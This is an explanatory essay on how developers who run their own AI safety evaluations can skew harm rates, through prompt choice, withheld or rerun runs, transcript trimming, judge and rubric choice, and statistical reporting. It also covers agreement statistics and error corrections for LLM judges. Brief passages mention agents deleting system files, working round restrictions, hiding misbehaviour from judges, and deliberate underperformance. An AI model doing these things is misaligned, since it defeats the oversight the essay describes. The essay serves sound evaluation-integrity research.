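# Trusting harm verdicts when the evaluator also controls the graded transcripts

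## How a harm verdict is made and who controls each step

An AI safety evaluation tests whether a model does harmful things, such as giving instructions for a weapon or deleting files without permission. The evaluator, whoever designs and runs the test, puts the model through many prepared situations and stores a record of each, called a transcript. A transcript contains the prompts, the model's replies, its calls to outside tools such as web search and, where the evaluator keeps it, the model's written reasoning. A grader reads each transcript and gives it a harm label, usually "harmful" or "not harmful". The harm rate is the share of transcripts labeled "harmful".

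Human graders are slow and expensive, so most evaluators now use an LLM judge, a large language model that reads the transcript and written instructions, called a rubric, and returns a label. Often the evaluator is also the developer, the company that built the model being tested. There are decent reasons for this, since the developer has the model before anyone else and knows how to run it, but one organisation then controls all of the many steps between the model's behaviour and the published number.

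### From prompts to transcripts

Suppose a developer wants to publish a harm rate for a new assistant. It begins by choosing prompts. Some public collections draw out more bad behaviour than others. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026), a study of LLM graders, reports that the same judge counted 58.1% of replies as non-refusals on a collection called MaliciousInstruct and 42.8% on another called AdvBench. After an adjustment for the topics the two share, the gap shrinks to 11.4 points and could be due to chance. A developer who wanted a low number could pick the milder collection or drop the prompts its model had failed in earlier tests.

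The choice of prompts can make a verdict unreliable even when nobody wants to skew it. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) list published tests that used only 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts, usually to save money or to focus on harder cases. The researchers often explained little or nothing about how they chose the prompts. Even a random sample of that size gives an imprecise estimate. If an attack works on 75 of 150 prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 58%.

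Next the developer runs the model and decides what tools it has, how long it may work and what standing instructions it gets. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on a small Llama model and succeeded 77% of the time with the usual standing instructions, but 47% of the time without them. When the test is a conversation, another model often plays the user, and the choice of that model matters too. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper on how such audits work, tested GPT-5.5 for deception in 120 conversations. The share of transcripts that complied with the rules was 82% when Grok 4.3 played the user and more than 90% when GPT-5.5 did. The higher figure might mean that the model behaved better, or only that a gentler user gave it fewer chances to lie.

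The time and money spent on a test also affect its result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking ability in which allowing ten times as much text raised performance by up to 59%. A developer that tests on a tight budget will therefore understate what its model can do, and one that wants a reassuring result can cite limited time or money to justify a tight budget.

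Some runs fail partway through, for example when a server drops the connection or the model crashes the simulated computer it is working on. The evaluator must then decide whether to repeat the run, score what there is of it or discard it. Inspect's *Handling Errors*, a manual page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, warns that automatic retries can unintentionally skew results, because inputs that trigger a bug get extra attempts. In a harm test, the extra attempts could easily favour the model, because a run that ended in a crash may be repeated while an uneventful one is not.

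An evaluator can also cheat simply by running a test several times and keeping the best result. When Fogliato and colleagues reran the same scenarios three times with identical settings, compliance ranged from 82% to 87%, so choosing the best run can add a few points without altering any transcripts.

Discarding results is often justified, which makes it hard to police. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of AI agents, dropped one test set-up after its researchers discovered, once the runs were over, that the set-up had been giving the agent actual examples from the test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks in a customer-service test. Removing those tasks raised the average score across 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. These were tests of skill, not harm, and both papers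 explained their exclusions openly. But an outsider who saw only the 40.0% figure could not tell whether the tasks were removed because they were faulty or because removing them gave a more convenient result.

The outsider needs a transcript register, a list of every run the evaluator started, including the failed, repeated and discarded ones. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how agents fail, shows the kind of accounting that a register makes possible. For its additional experiments, it reports 2,073 planned runs and 2,062 scored runs, and attributes the missing 11 to technical failures.

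### From transcripts to a published number

Stored transcripts are messy, so software usually converts them into readable text for the grader. In *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe how their software copied the agent's messages but silently left out every tool call. Agents often make a tool call without writing a message, so 53 of the 60 steps being judged came out blank. The files still matched their digital fingerprints, which can only reveal changes made after a file is created.

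The judges' answers did not expose the fault either. One judge, built on Claude Opus 5, declined to decide at least once on every blank step. Another, built on GPT-5.6 Luna, flagged 22 of the 27 blank steps that should have counted as correct. After the researchers restored the missing tool calls, the Opus judge flagged 20 of the 30 faulty steps, up from 2. This bug was accidental, but a developer with a motive could deliberately cut the tool calls or the written reasoning, where an agent's harmful acts and plans are most likely to appear.

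Ordinary trimming, which evaluators do because long transcripts cost money to grade, can have a much milder effect on verdicts. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports a second grading of 120 customer-service episodes with nothing cut. The main judge changed its verdict on 8 of them, five from fail to pass and three from pass to fail.

The evaluator also chooses which transcripts go to the grader. It may skip runs too long for the grader to read, or a whole class of tests that the grader handles poorly. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tried twelve kinds of jailbreak (a prompt built to get round a model's refusals) and disclosed that they left one kind out of the results because of a limitation in their automated grader. Another evaluator could give the same reason for leaving out a kind of jailbreak that they had noticed worked especially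 well.

The wording of a rubric can change the harm rate even when the definition of harm stays the same. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote twelve versions of a judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and had a single judge apply them to the same replies. The harm rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3 but varied by only 2.1 points for GPT-4.1, so the effect depends heavily on the model under test. Zhang had no human labels to show which wording was right. A developer without such labels could, in good faith, choose the wording that gives its model a low harm rate.

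Small decisions about borderline cases also affect the results. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, classifying one disputed type of reply as evasive rather than as a refusal added 8.9 points to the non-refusal rate.

The evaluator can change the verdict about as much by choosing the judge. On identical transcripts, Fogliato and colleagues got a compliance rate of 80% with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge and 95% with Grok 4.3, or failure rates of 20% and 5%. An evaluator could try several judges and keep the most lenient one, or use whichever judge came with the software.

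After grading, the individual results are combined into an overall score. Inspect's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four test items: one correct answer, one wrong answer, one that crashed during scoring and one on which the judge's output was unreadable. If the evaluator has set the run to continue after an error, the software leaves the last two out of the total and reports 50%. In a harm test, the evaluator would likewise have to decide whether to count a run without a verdict as harmless, count it as harmful or leave it out. Zhang excluded 4.6% of all judgements as unreadable, and checked that the main conclusions held when those judgements were treated in other ways.

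The rule for combining labels also affects the measured harm rate. Fogliato and colleagues count a transcript as a failure if it breaks any of several criteria. If a judge wrongly flags each criterion with probability α, independently of the others, then a harmless transcript judged on k criteria gets a false flag with probability 1 − (1 − α)^k. With an error rate of 2%, five criteria give about 10% false flags and ten give about 18%. A developer can therefore lower its measured harm rate by merging criteria, without changing the model.

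The last step is publication, where the developer decides which results to print and how much to explain. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) note in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that organisations differ in their test protocols, judges and reporting habits, which makes their figures hard to compare. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report which runs they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgement. Kirgis and colleagues want the stored record to include exactly what the grader saw, the rubric and the decision. Rechecking most published harm rates would require at least that information.

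### Two different failures

A harm rate can be wrong because of a grading failure, in which the grader misjudges the transcripts because the rubric is loose, the judge is lenient, or the judge misses a subtle lie. It can also be wrong because of a selection failure, in which every label is correct but the transcripts are unrepresentative. For example, the evaluator may have used mild prompts, kept only the best of several reruns, or removed unfavorable runs.

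An independent grader helps with grading failure because someone with no stake in the result has no reason to lean towards "not harmful". Honest mistakes will remain, but a second grader can find many of them by reading the same transcripts.

Selection failure leaves no such evidence. A grader who receives 400 harmless transcripts and labels them all harmless has made no mistakes, whether the developer ran 400 tests or 4,000. Five more graders would return the same answer, and more transcripts from the same source would not help either. As Fogliato and colleagues point out, a larger sample only makes the estimate more precise for the kind of transcript the test was set up to produce, and a situation that never came up in the test cannot affect the estimated rate.

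Careless or selective formatting counts as a selection failure, although it happens inside a transcript. An outside judge reading the blank steps in Xia and colleagues' pipeline would have lacked the same information as an inside judge.

### Reliability, validity and blinding

Reliability is the degree to which different graders, or the same grader on different occasions, give the same label. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) reports that LLM judges with a separate rubric for each prompt agreed with one another on more than 93% of labels. (Some agreement happens by luck, which is why researchers also report corrected figures such as kappa.)

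Validity is how well the labels match the harm they are meant to measure. Labels can easily be reliable without being valid. Maple and colleagues found that LLM judges tended to call safe replies unsafe. Two judges with the same bias could agree on every transcript and still mislabel the same safe replies.

Blinding hides from the grader which model, version or company a transcript comes from, so that what the grader knows about the stakes doesn't influence the label. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of influence by adding one sentence about consequences to a judge's instructions. A judge from the DeepSeek family flagged 33.1% of a set of borderline replies as unsafe. When told that high scores would put the graded model in front of millions of users, it flagged 23.3% of the same replies, and its written reasoning never mentioned the added sentence.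 That was their most extreme result, though 58 of their 72 comparisons showed either a softer verdict or no change.

### Conflict of interest

The steps above describe a conflict of interest and are not accusations against developers. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* quotes a definition of the term from the US Institute of Medicine: circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. Here the primary interest is an accurate harm rate, and the secondary interest is a product launch, a share price or a colleague's bonus.

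The definition describes a position, so a conflict of interest can exist even if nobody has done anything wrong. The University of New Mexico's guidance says that finding one does not imply unethical conduct. A scrupulous safety team inside a developer has a conflict of interest in the same sense as a dishonest one. An outside grader may also have one if the developer pays it and decides whether to hire it again.

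### Four arrangements

How much a reader has to take on trust depends on which steps the developer has handed over to others. Four arrangements cover most possibilities.

| Arrangement | Who runs the tests | Who picks the transcripts to grade | Who grades | What the reader still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-run | Developer | Developer | Developer | Every step |
| Supplied transcripts | Developer | Developer | Outsider | That the set is representative and nobody has cut anything important |
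| Register sampling | Developer | Outsider, at random from a complete register | Outsider | That the register really is complete, and that the prompts and settings were fair |
| Outside-run | Outsider | Outsider | Outsider | That the outsider is competent and independent, and tested the model the public will get |

Sending transcripts to an outside grader helps greatly with grading failure but not with selection failure, because the developer still chooses which transcripts to send. Register sampling is the cheapest arrangement that addresses both. The developer still runs the tests, which is the expensive part, and the outsider draws transcripts at random from the register of runs (an audit sample) and grades them again. This works only if the developer cannot quietly leave runs off the register, and it cannot fix a test whose prompts were too gentle.

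The usual objection to opening the records is a serious one, because a transcript of a successful jailbreak shows readers how to repeat it. Maple and colleagues withhold their attack prompts from the public for this reason but keep the underlying evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers.

Even an outside evaluator who runs every test depends on the developer for access. For example, the evaluator may be able to see a model's written reasoning only if the developer shares it. OpenAI says that since GPT-5 it has shared this reasoning with two outside evaluation groups, METR and Apollo Research, when they needed it to check for deception or deliberate underperformance.

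## Agreement statistics and what they leave out

The usual way to check a grader is to have a second one label the same transcripts and count how often the two agree. When harm is rare, high agreement is weak evidence that the labels are accurate, because two graders who call nearly every transcript safe will agree nearly all the time, even if neither can recognise a harmful one.

### Cohen's kappa and rare harm

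In 1960 Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for lucky agreement, now known as Cohen's kappa. Suppose two graders, A and B, label the same 1,000 transcripts:

| | B says harmful | B says safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says harmful | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| A says safe | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

They agree on 940 transcripts, or 94%. But each grader calls 5% of the transcripts harmful, and two people handing out labels at random in those proportions would both say "harmful" 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time and both say "safe" 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time. That makes 90.5% agreement from luck alone. Kappa measures how much of the remaining gap the graders closed:

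kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than luck, and a negative value means worse than luck.

Now suppose that half the transcripts are harmful. The graders both say "harmful" on 470, both say "safe" on 470, and each flags 30 that the other passes. They still agree on 94%, but chance agreement is only 50%, so kappa is 0.88. The graders disagree on 60 transcripts in both cases, but those disagreements matter more when harm is rare, because they make up 60 of the 80 transcripts that either grader flagged, compared with 60 of 530 when harm is common.

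If grader A calls every transcript safe and grader B flags a few, observed agreement equals chance agreement and kappa is zero. Therefore, if a developer hands over only harmless transcripts, an outsider cannot measure whether its judge can spot a harmful one.

Some statisticians think kappa understates agreement on rare categories. Their best argument is that kappa can change even when the graders' accuracy doesn't. Suppose two graders each classify 95% of harmful transcripts and 95% of harmless ones correctly, and make their mistakes independently. They agree 90.5% of the time, whatever the share of harmful transcripts, but their kappa is 0.81 when half the transcripts are harmful, 0.45 when 5% are, and 0.14 when 1% are.

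This is true, but the labels do get worse. At a harm rate of 1%, each of those graders flags about 59 of every 1,000 transcripts, and fewer than 10 of those 59 are harmful. A low kappa is a fair warning about these labels, even if the graders are as skilled as ever.

### Gwet's AC1

*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) presents the best-known alternative, which keeps the form of Cohen's equation but replaces the term for chance agreement. In Gwet's model, a grader either knows the right label or flips a fair coin, and an agreement counts as chance only if at least one grader flipped. Since a coin flip produces agreement half the time, chance agreement is half the probability that at least one grader flipped.

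Nobody can observe that probability, so Gwet approximated it by 4π(1 − π), where π is the average share of transcripts that the two graders call harmful. This makes chance agreement 2π(1 − π). In the 1,000-transcript example it is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, so:

AC1 = (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) ≈ 0.93

So the same table yields 0.37 if chance agreement is put at 90.5%, and 0.93 if it is put at 9.5%. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that AC1's value for chance agreement, 2π(1 − π), is the probability that two unrelated graders *disagree* if both call the same share π harmful. This is why the two percentages add up to 100. As harm gets rarer, that probability falls, so AC1 rises for any given level of raw agreement.

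AC1 can be oddly high when graders flag few transcripts. Two graders who each flag a random 5% of transcripts would have a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of about 0.90. If each flagged 50 transcripts out of 1,000 with no overlap, AC1 would still be 0.89.

Gwet illustrates how kappa can go wrong with an example in which two raters classify 125 people as positive or negative. Both say "positive" for 118, and they disagree on the other seven. They agree 94.4% of the time, but a statistic closely related to kappa comes out slightly below zero, which Gwet considers absurd. The low score can be defended, though, if the negative label is the one that matters, because the raters never agreed on it.

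The same dispute shows up in real diagnoses. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-authored, compared the two statistics on interviews for personality disorders. One pair of raters assessed eight patients for avoidant personality disorder, agreed that seven did not have it and disagreed on the eighth. Kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.86. The paper concludes that AC1 is superior, but the raters never agreed that a patient had the disorder, so these eight assessments cannot show whether they can recognise it.

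Researchers who study LLM judges have begun to make the same switch. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately lopsided, and reports AC1 and PABAK instead. PABAK is twice the raw agreement, minus one, which would be 0.88 for the 1,000 transcripts above. An evaluator whose transcripts rarely contain harm could give the same reason for omitting kappa and report a much higher number. Kappa is the safer headline figure for harm labels, because the rare category is the one that matters most. Printing all four counts is better still, since readers can then calculate any agreement statistic themselves.

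### Larger panels and missing labels

Cohen's kappa works for two graders who both label every transcript. For larger panels, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which needs the same number of labels on every transcript, though different people may supply them. To calculate it, they find the share of grader pairs that agree on each transcript, then average those shares. If two of three graders say "harmful" and the third disagrees, one of the three pairs agrees, so the transcript scores one third. They estimate chance agreement from the pooled labels of the whole panel.

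Suppose three graders read 1,000 transcripts. Nobody flags 900 of them, one grader flags 60, two flag 20 and all three flag 20. Average agreement between pairs of graders is 94.7%, the agreement expected by chance is 89.9% and Fleiss' kappa is about 0.47.

Krippendorff's alpha covers messier cases, such as when some graders skipped some transcripts or when labels are scores for severity. It starts from disagreement:

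alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha lets an evaluator treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, which plain kappa can't do. With two graders, two labels and no missing data, alpha is nearly the same as kappa. In the 1,000-transcript example, alpha is 1 − 0.06/0.095, or 0.37, which matches kappa. Both alpha and Fleiss' kappa fall when harm is rare, for the same reason Cohen's kappa does.

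### What counts as "substantial" agreement

Papers often describe kappa in words, calling 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". The labels come from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977), where Landis and Koch introduced them to discuss one example, two neurologists' diagnoses of multiple sclerosis. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". A kappa of 0.37 is "fair" on their scale but "poor" on one by Joseph Fleiss, and Wongpakaran and colleagues print both scales.

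The cut-offs work badly for harm rates. Suppose careful human readers find 50 harmful transcripts in 1,000. One LLM judge also flags 50, but only 32 of those are harmful, and its kappa with the humans is 0.62. A second judge flags 30, all correctly, and has a kappa of 0.74. The cut-offs class both kappas as "substantial". The first judge misses more than a third of the harmful transcripts, but its harm rate is exactly 5% because its false alarms cancel out its misses. The second judge has the higher kappa, but its harm rate is 3%, which is two-fifths too low.

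Whether a given kappa is good enough depends on what the labels are for, as the statistics text *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* also says. A judge that selects transcripts for human review has to catch most of the harmful ones, while a judge that estimates a harm rate needs errors that cancel out or can be corrected for.

Using terms like "fair" and "almost perfect" is worse with AC1 than with kappa, because they were made for kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against it, as do Vach and Gerke. In the 1,000-transcript example, replacing kappa with AC1 would change the graders' agreement from "fair" to "almost perfect" even though every label stayed the same.

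### A test of 21 judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the largest comparison of these statistics for LLM judges. It uses about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges from nine companies. The judges picked the better of two answers, so the results are about quality and not harm.

One of the three benchmarks was MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons that human experts had also judged. The LLM judges matched the experts on 79% to 85% of these, but each judge's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points lower than its raw agreement. Even the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a kappa of only 0.51, despite 85% raw agreement.

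Chance agreement, the paper's explanation for this gap, can't account for all of it. MT-Bench allows three verdicts (the first answer, the second, or a tie), and the paper takes chance agreement to be about one third. At that rate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, well above the 0.48 the paper quotes. Ties probably explain much of the difference, because the raw agreement figure leaves out every comparison that the experts called a tie, and kappa apparently doesn't. The gap was also smaller on two other benchmarks, at about 24 and 10 points, so 33 to 41 points is not a standard discount to apply to other agreement figures.

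In the third benchmark, RewardBench, the standard software always lists the better answer first, so every correct label is the same and every judge gets a kappa of zero. When Norman and colleagues shuffled the order, kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

The study's most useful finding is that a judge can give repeatable verdicts and still be biased by the order of the answers. Each judge graded the same comparisons three to five times, and Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was the most consistent, with an alpha of 0.992 between its own runs. But swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 19% of the MT-Bench comparisons and 37% of those on the harder JudgeBench, because in those cases it was consistently choosing by position. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less consistent between runs (0.958) but had almost no position bias.

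Harm labels usually don't involve comparing a first and second answer, so position bias may not matter for them. But repeatable harm verdicts can still be wrong, since a judge that always ignored tool calls would give the same harm rate every time.

### Shared mistakes count as agreement

None of these statistics can reveal a mistake that all the graders share. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 transcripts are harmful. In 50 of them the harm is plain from the model's final reply, and in the other 50 it appears only in a tool call. If the rubric covers only the final reply, two careful graders will flag the same 50 transcripts. Their kappa, AC1 and alpha will all be 1, but they will report a harm rate of 5% when the true rate is 10%.

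LLM judges with different rubrics can also share a blind spot, for example if they were trained on much the same text or if one learned from another's outputs. Faulty transcripts have a similar effect, as with the blank steps in Xia and colleagues' pipeline. AC1 is particularly unsuited to finding such errors because Gwet's model assumes that every label is correct unless the grader chose it at random.

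The same problem limits what a panel of judges can do. If three judges each miss 20% of harmful transcripts, a majority vote misses only about 10% when their errors are independent, but still 20% when they all miss the same ones. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a three-judge vote had a kappa of 0.74 with human raters, against 0.75 for the best judge alone. Shared errors could explain why the vote did no better, but the two weaker judges could also have lowered its agreement with the raters.

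### Correcting a harm rate for the judge's errors

To learn whether a judge's labels are valid, an evaluator needs to compare them with more reliable labels, usually those of careful human readers. Human labels can be wrong too, but an evaluator who treats them as correct can describe the judge's accuracy with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of harmful transcripts that the judge labels harmful, and specificity is the share of harmless transcripts that it labels harmless.

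If the true harm rate is θ, the judge will report

reported rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

where the first part is correct flags and the second is false alarms. Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

θ = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

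Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.99 flags 4% of transcripts as harmful. The corrected harm rate is (0.04 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.03/0.59, or about 5.1%. In 10,000 transcripts, about 508 would be harmful. The judge would flag 305 of these and miss 203. It would also flag 95 harmless transcripts, for a total of 400 flagged.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high. An imperfect judge therefore makes a dangerous model and a safe one look more alike than they are. For the judge in this example, the crossover is at about 2.4%. A model with a true harm rate of 1% would appear to have a rate of 1.6%, and one with a true rate of 10% would appear to have 6.9%.

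When harm is rare, the correction depends heavily on specificity, because nearly all the transcripts are harmless and even a small false-alarm rate produces many false positives. If the specificity were 0.97 instead of 0.99, the corrected rate would fall from 5.1% to 1.8%. Lowering the sensitivity from 0.60 to 0.50 would only raise the corrected rate from 5.1% to 6.1%.

That matters because evaluators have to estimate both error rates from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

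[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here p is the reported rate, n is the number of transcripts the judge labelled, Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful transcripts with human labels. Suppose the judge labelled 10,000 transcripts, and its error rates come from 200 harmless transcripts (2 false alarms) and 100 harmful ones (60 caught). The 95% confidence interval for the uncorrected rate is 3.6% to 4.4%, which seems very precise. With Lee and colleagues' small-sample adjustment, the interval for the corrected rate is about 1.5% to 7.3%. Most of that width comes from the two false alarms, which could easily have been none or five.

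A researcher can also use simulation to carry the uncertainty over to the corrected rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a judge to match comments in scientific reviews, redrew the judge's error rates and the sample of papers 10,000 times and applied the correction each time. The judge's specificity was 91/94, so the study had to set the corrected rate to zero whenever the reported rate was below 3.2%. Many published harm rates would be too low for such a judge to measure.

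No correction can help if the judge finds no defects. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle customer transactions, the judge reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. When the reported defect rate is zero, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the judge's sensitivity.

The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the new transcripts as on the ones used to measure them. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* with two judges that graded answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for one model's answers and 1.09 for another's, where a sum of 1 is no better than guessing. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores using the judge's error rates on only one model's answers, the corrected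 scores could rank the wrong model higher with high confidence.

A harm evaluator could make the same mistake by reusing last year's error rates. Suppose a new model hides its misbehaviour better, so that the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.60 to 0.30. If the true harm rate is 10%, the judge will report 3.9%, and correcting this with the old error rates will give only 4.9%.

### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

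Prediction-powered inference avoids having to estimate the two error rates separately. The judge labels a large set of transcripts, and humans and the judge both label a small random sample from the same pool. The evaluator works out how far the judge's harm rate was off in the small sample, then adjusts the large-sample rate by that amount:

estimate = judge's rate in the large set − (judge's rate − human rate in the small sample)

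Suppose the judge flags 4% of 10,000 transcripts. In a random sample of 500 more, it flags 20 and humans flag 25, with 15 in common. The judge's rate in the sample is 4% and the human rate is 5%, so the estimate is 4% + 1% = 5%. The same labels can be used in other ways, with different margins of error:

| Method | Labels used | Estimated harm rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 10,000 judge labels | 4.0% | ±0.4 points |
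| Humans alone | 500 human labels | 5.0% | ±1.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | Both | 5.0% | ±2.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | Both | 5.0% | ±1.6 points |

Using the judge's labels alone gives the narrowest margin of error but the wrong estimate. The Rogan-Gladen correction does slightly worse than using only the human labels, which is common with weak judges. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on a popular chatbot benchmark and found none accurate enough for the corrected rate to beat an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. By their formula, when the true harm rate is 5%, a judge would have to be right about 96% of the time on both harmful and harmless transcripts to beat that estimate.

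Prediction-powered inference does better here, but the gain is modest, equivalent to having about 750 human labels instead of 500. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference always has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. It also describes PPI++, a version that gives the judge's labels less weight when the judge is poor and ignores them if they are useless.

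Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen anyway, because prediction-powered inference can fail when harm is more or less common in the human-labelled set than in the rest. Since harm is rare, an evaluator might sensibly fill half the human-labelled set with known harmful transcripts to learn more about what the judge misses. In that set, the harm rate from the judge in this example would be about 19 percentage points below the rate from the humans, and prediction-powered inference would put the overall harm rate at over 23%. Rogan-Gladen would still give about 5%, provided the judge's error rates stayed the same.

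Fiedler's results make a random sample of the new model's own transcripts the safer choice for estimating a single harm rate, because it doesn't rely on error rates measured elsewhere. But the sample has to be random, as Chen and colleagues' proofs assume. If the evaluator picked 500 easy transcripts on which the judge and the humans were bound to agree, the adjustment would be zero, and human readers would appear to have confirmed the 4%.

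## What control of the transcripts can do to a harm rate

Even if the grader never makes a mistake, a developer who controls the transcripts can publish a harm rate far below the true one, because the grader can label only the transcripts it receives.

### Withheld runs

A developer runs 1,000 tests and submits 900 transcripts, of which 18 are harmful. The reported harm rate is 18/900, or 2.0%. Nobody outside the company knows what happened in the other 100 runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from 1.8% (18/1,000), if all of them were harmless, to 11.8% (118/1,000), if all of them were harmful.

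In general, if a developer starts N runs and submits n of them, and h of those are harmful, the true harm rate θ lies in this range:

h/N ≤ θ ≤ (h + N − n)/N

The width of the range is (N − n)/N, the share of runs that the developer withheld. The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives the same bound for any survey or experiment with missing results, and stresses that more data of the same kind can't narrow it. If the developer ran 100,000 tests and submitted 90,000 transcripts, 1,800 of them harmful, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.8% to 11.8%.

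When harm is rare, the true rate can be much further above the reported rate than below it. Here it can be at most 0.2 points lower, but up to 9.8 points higher. A developer can also lower the reported rate substantially by withholding only a few runs. If 50 of 1,000 runs are harmful and the developer removes 31 of them, 19 harmful runs remain out of 969, and the rate falls from 5% to about 2%.

The upper end may be too pessimistic, since it's unlikely that every missing run was harmful. In 1954, three statisticians suggested a similar worst-case calculation for surveys, and one of them, William Cochran, later decided that it gave values too large to be useful. Researchers usually assume instead that data are missing at random, which here would mean that the withheld runs were harmful about as often as the others. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible even for people who drop out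 of a study. It is even less credible when a developer could read the transcripts before choosing which to submit.

The bound also requires the developer to disclose N. A reader who sees 900 transcripts but doesn't know how many runs there were can't put a useful upper limit on the harm rate. Disclosure can also show that the problem is small. *From Evidence to Action* accounted for all but 11 of its 2,073 planned runs, so its range would be only about half a percentage point wide.

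### Crashed runs and rules fixed in advance

Evaluators often have a good reason to leave out a run. If a server fails before the model receives the prompt, the transcript contains no behaviour to grade, and the failure is unrelated to what the model would have done. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) shows how such cases narrow the bound, using an HIV survey in Malawi where some results were missing only because of careless data collection.

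Suppose a server outage explains 80 of the 100 missing runs in the first example, and the developer gives no reason for the other 20. If the outage struck at random, the remaining 920 runs are representative, and the true rate lies between 2.0% (18/920) and 4.1% (38/920), a much narrower range than 1.8% to 11.8%.

But crashes aren't always random. An agent may crash its computer by deleting system files, and a developer that discards crashed runs then discards some of the worst behaviour. An agent may also run out of time because it spent hours trying to get round a restriction. An outsider would have to read the log up to the point of failure to know why the run failed.

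A developer can make its exclusions more believable by writing the rule before the first run. For example, it could promise to exclude a run only if the connection failed before the model's first reply. Anyone with the register and the logs could then apply the rule and get the same list. Without such a rule, the developer might notice that 30 of its 50 harmful runs lasted more than an hour, and exclude all runs of that length on the grounds that customers rarely let the agent work for so long. Even if that is true, the exclusion is less believable because the developer chose it after seeing the results.

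*SafeStart* (2026), a study of a cheaper way to run large models, has a good example of a mechanical rule for selecting test requests. After freezing all their settings, the researchers assembled 889 new requests for a final test. They kept a request only if text-matching software found no near-copy of it in their earlier test sets or elsewhere in the new one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, wants developers to go further and publish their harm categories, sampling plan, target detection rates and decision criteria before they decide whether to release a model.

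Fixing the exclusion rule in advance prevents the developer from dropping runs because their results are inconvenient, but the rule can still be a bad one. For example, a rule that drops every crashed run would be misleading. A cautious evaluator would report the harm rate twice, once without the crashed runs and once counting them all as harmful.

### Publishing the lowest of several runs

A developer can lower its published harm rate by repeating a whole test and publishing only the lowest result. Suppose the true harm rate is 5% and each run uses 200 prompts. A run will produce 10 harmful transcripts on average, but chance typically moves the measured rate about 1.5 points up or down. If the developer publishes the lowest of ten runs, the published rate will average about 2.8%. (The usual bell-curve approximation gives 2.6%.) The lowest of two runs would average 4.1%, and the lowest of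 twenty 2.4%, so most of the reduction comes from the first few repeats.

Larger tests reduce this effect. With 2,000 prompts in each run, the lowest rate from ten runs would average about 4.3%. Reusing the same prompts also reduces it, because a model handles many prompts the same way every time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tried each prompt 20 times on a small Llama model, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the replies are. A single try matched the majority verdict 92.5% of the time.

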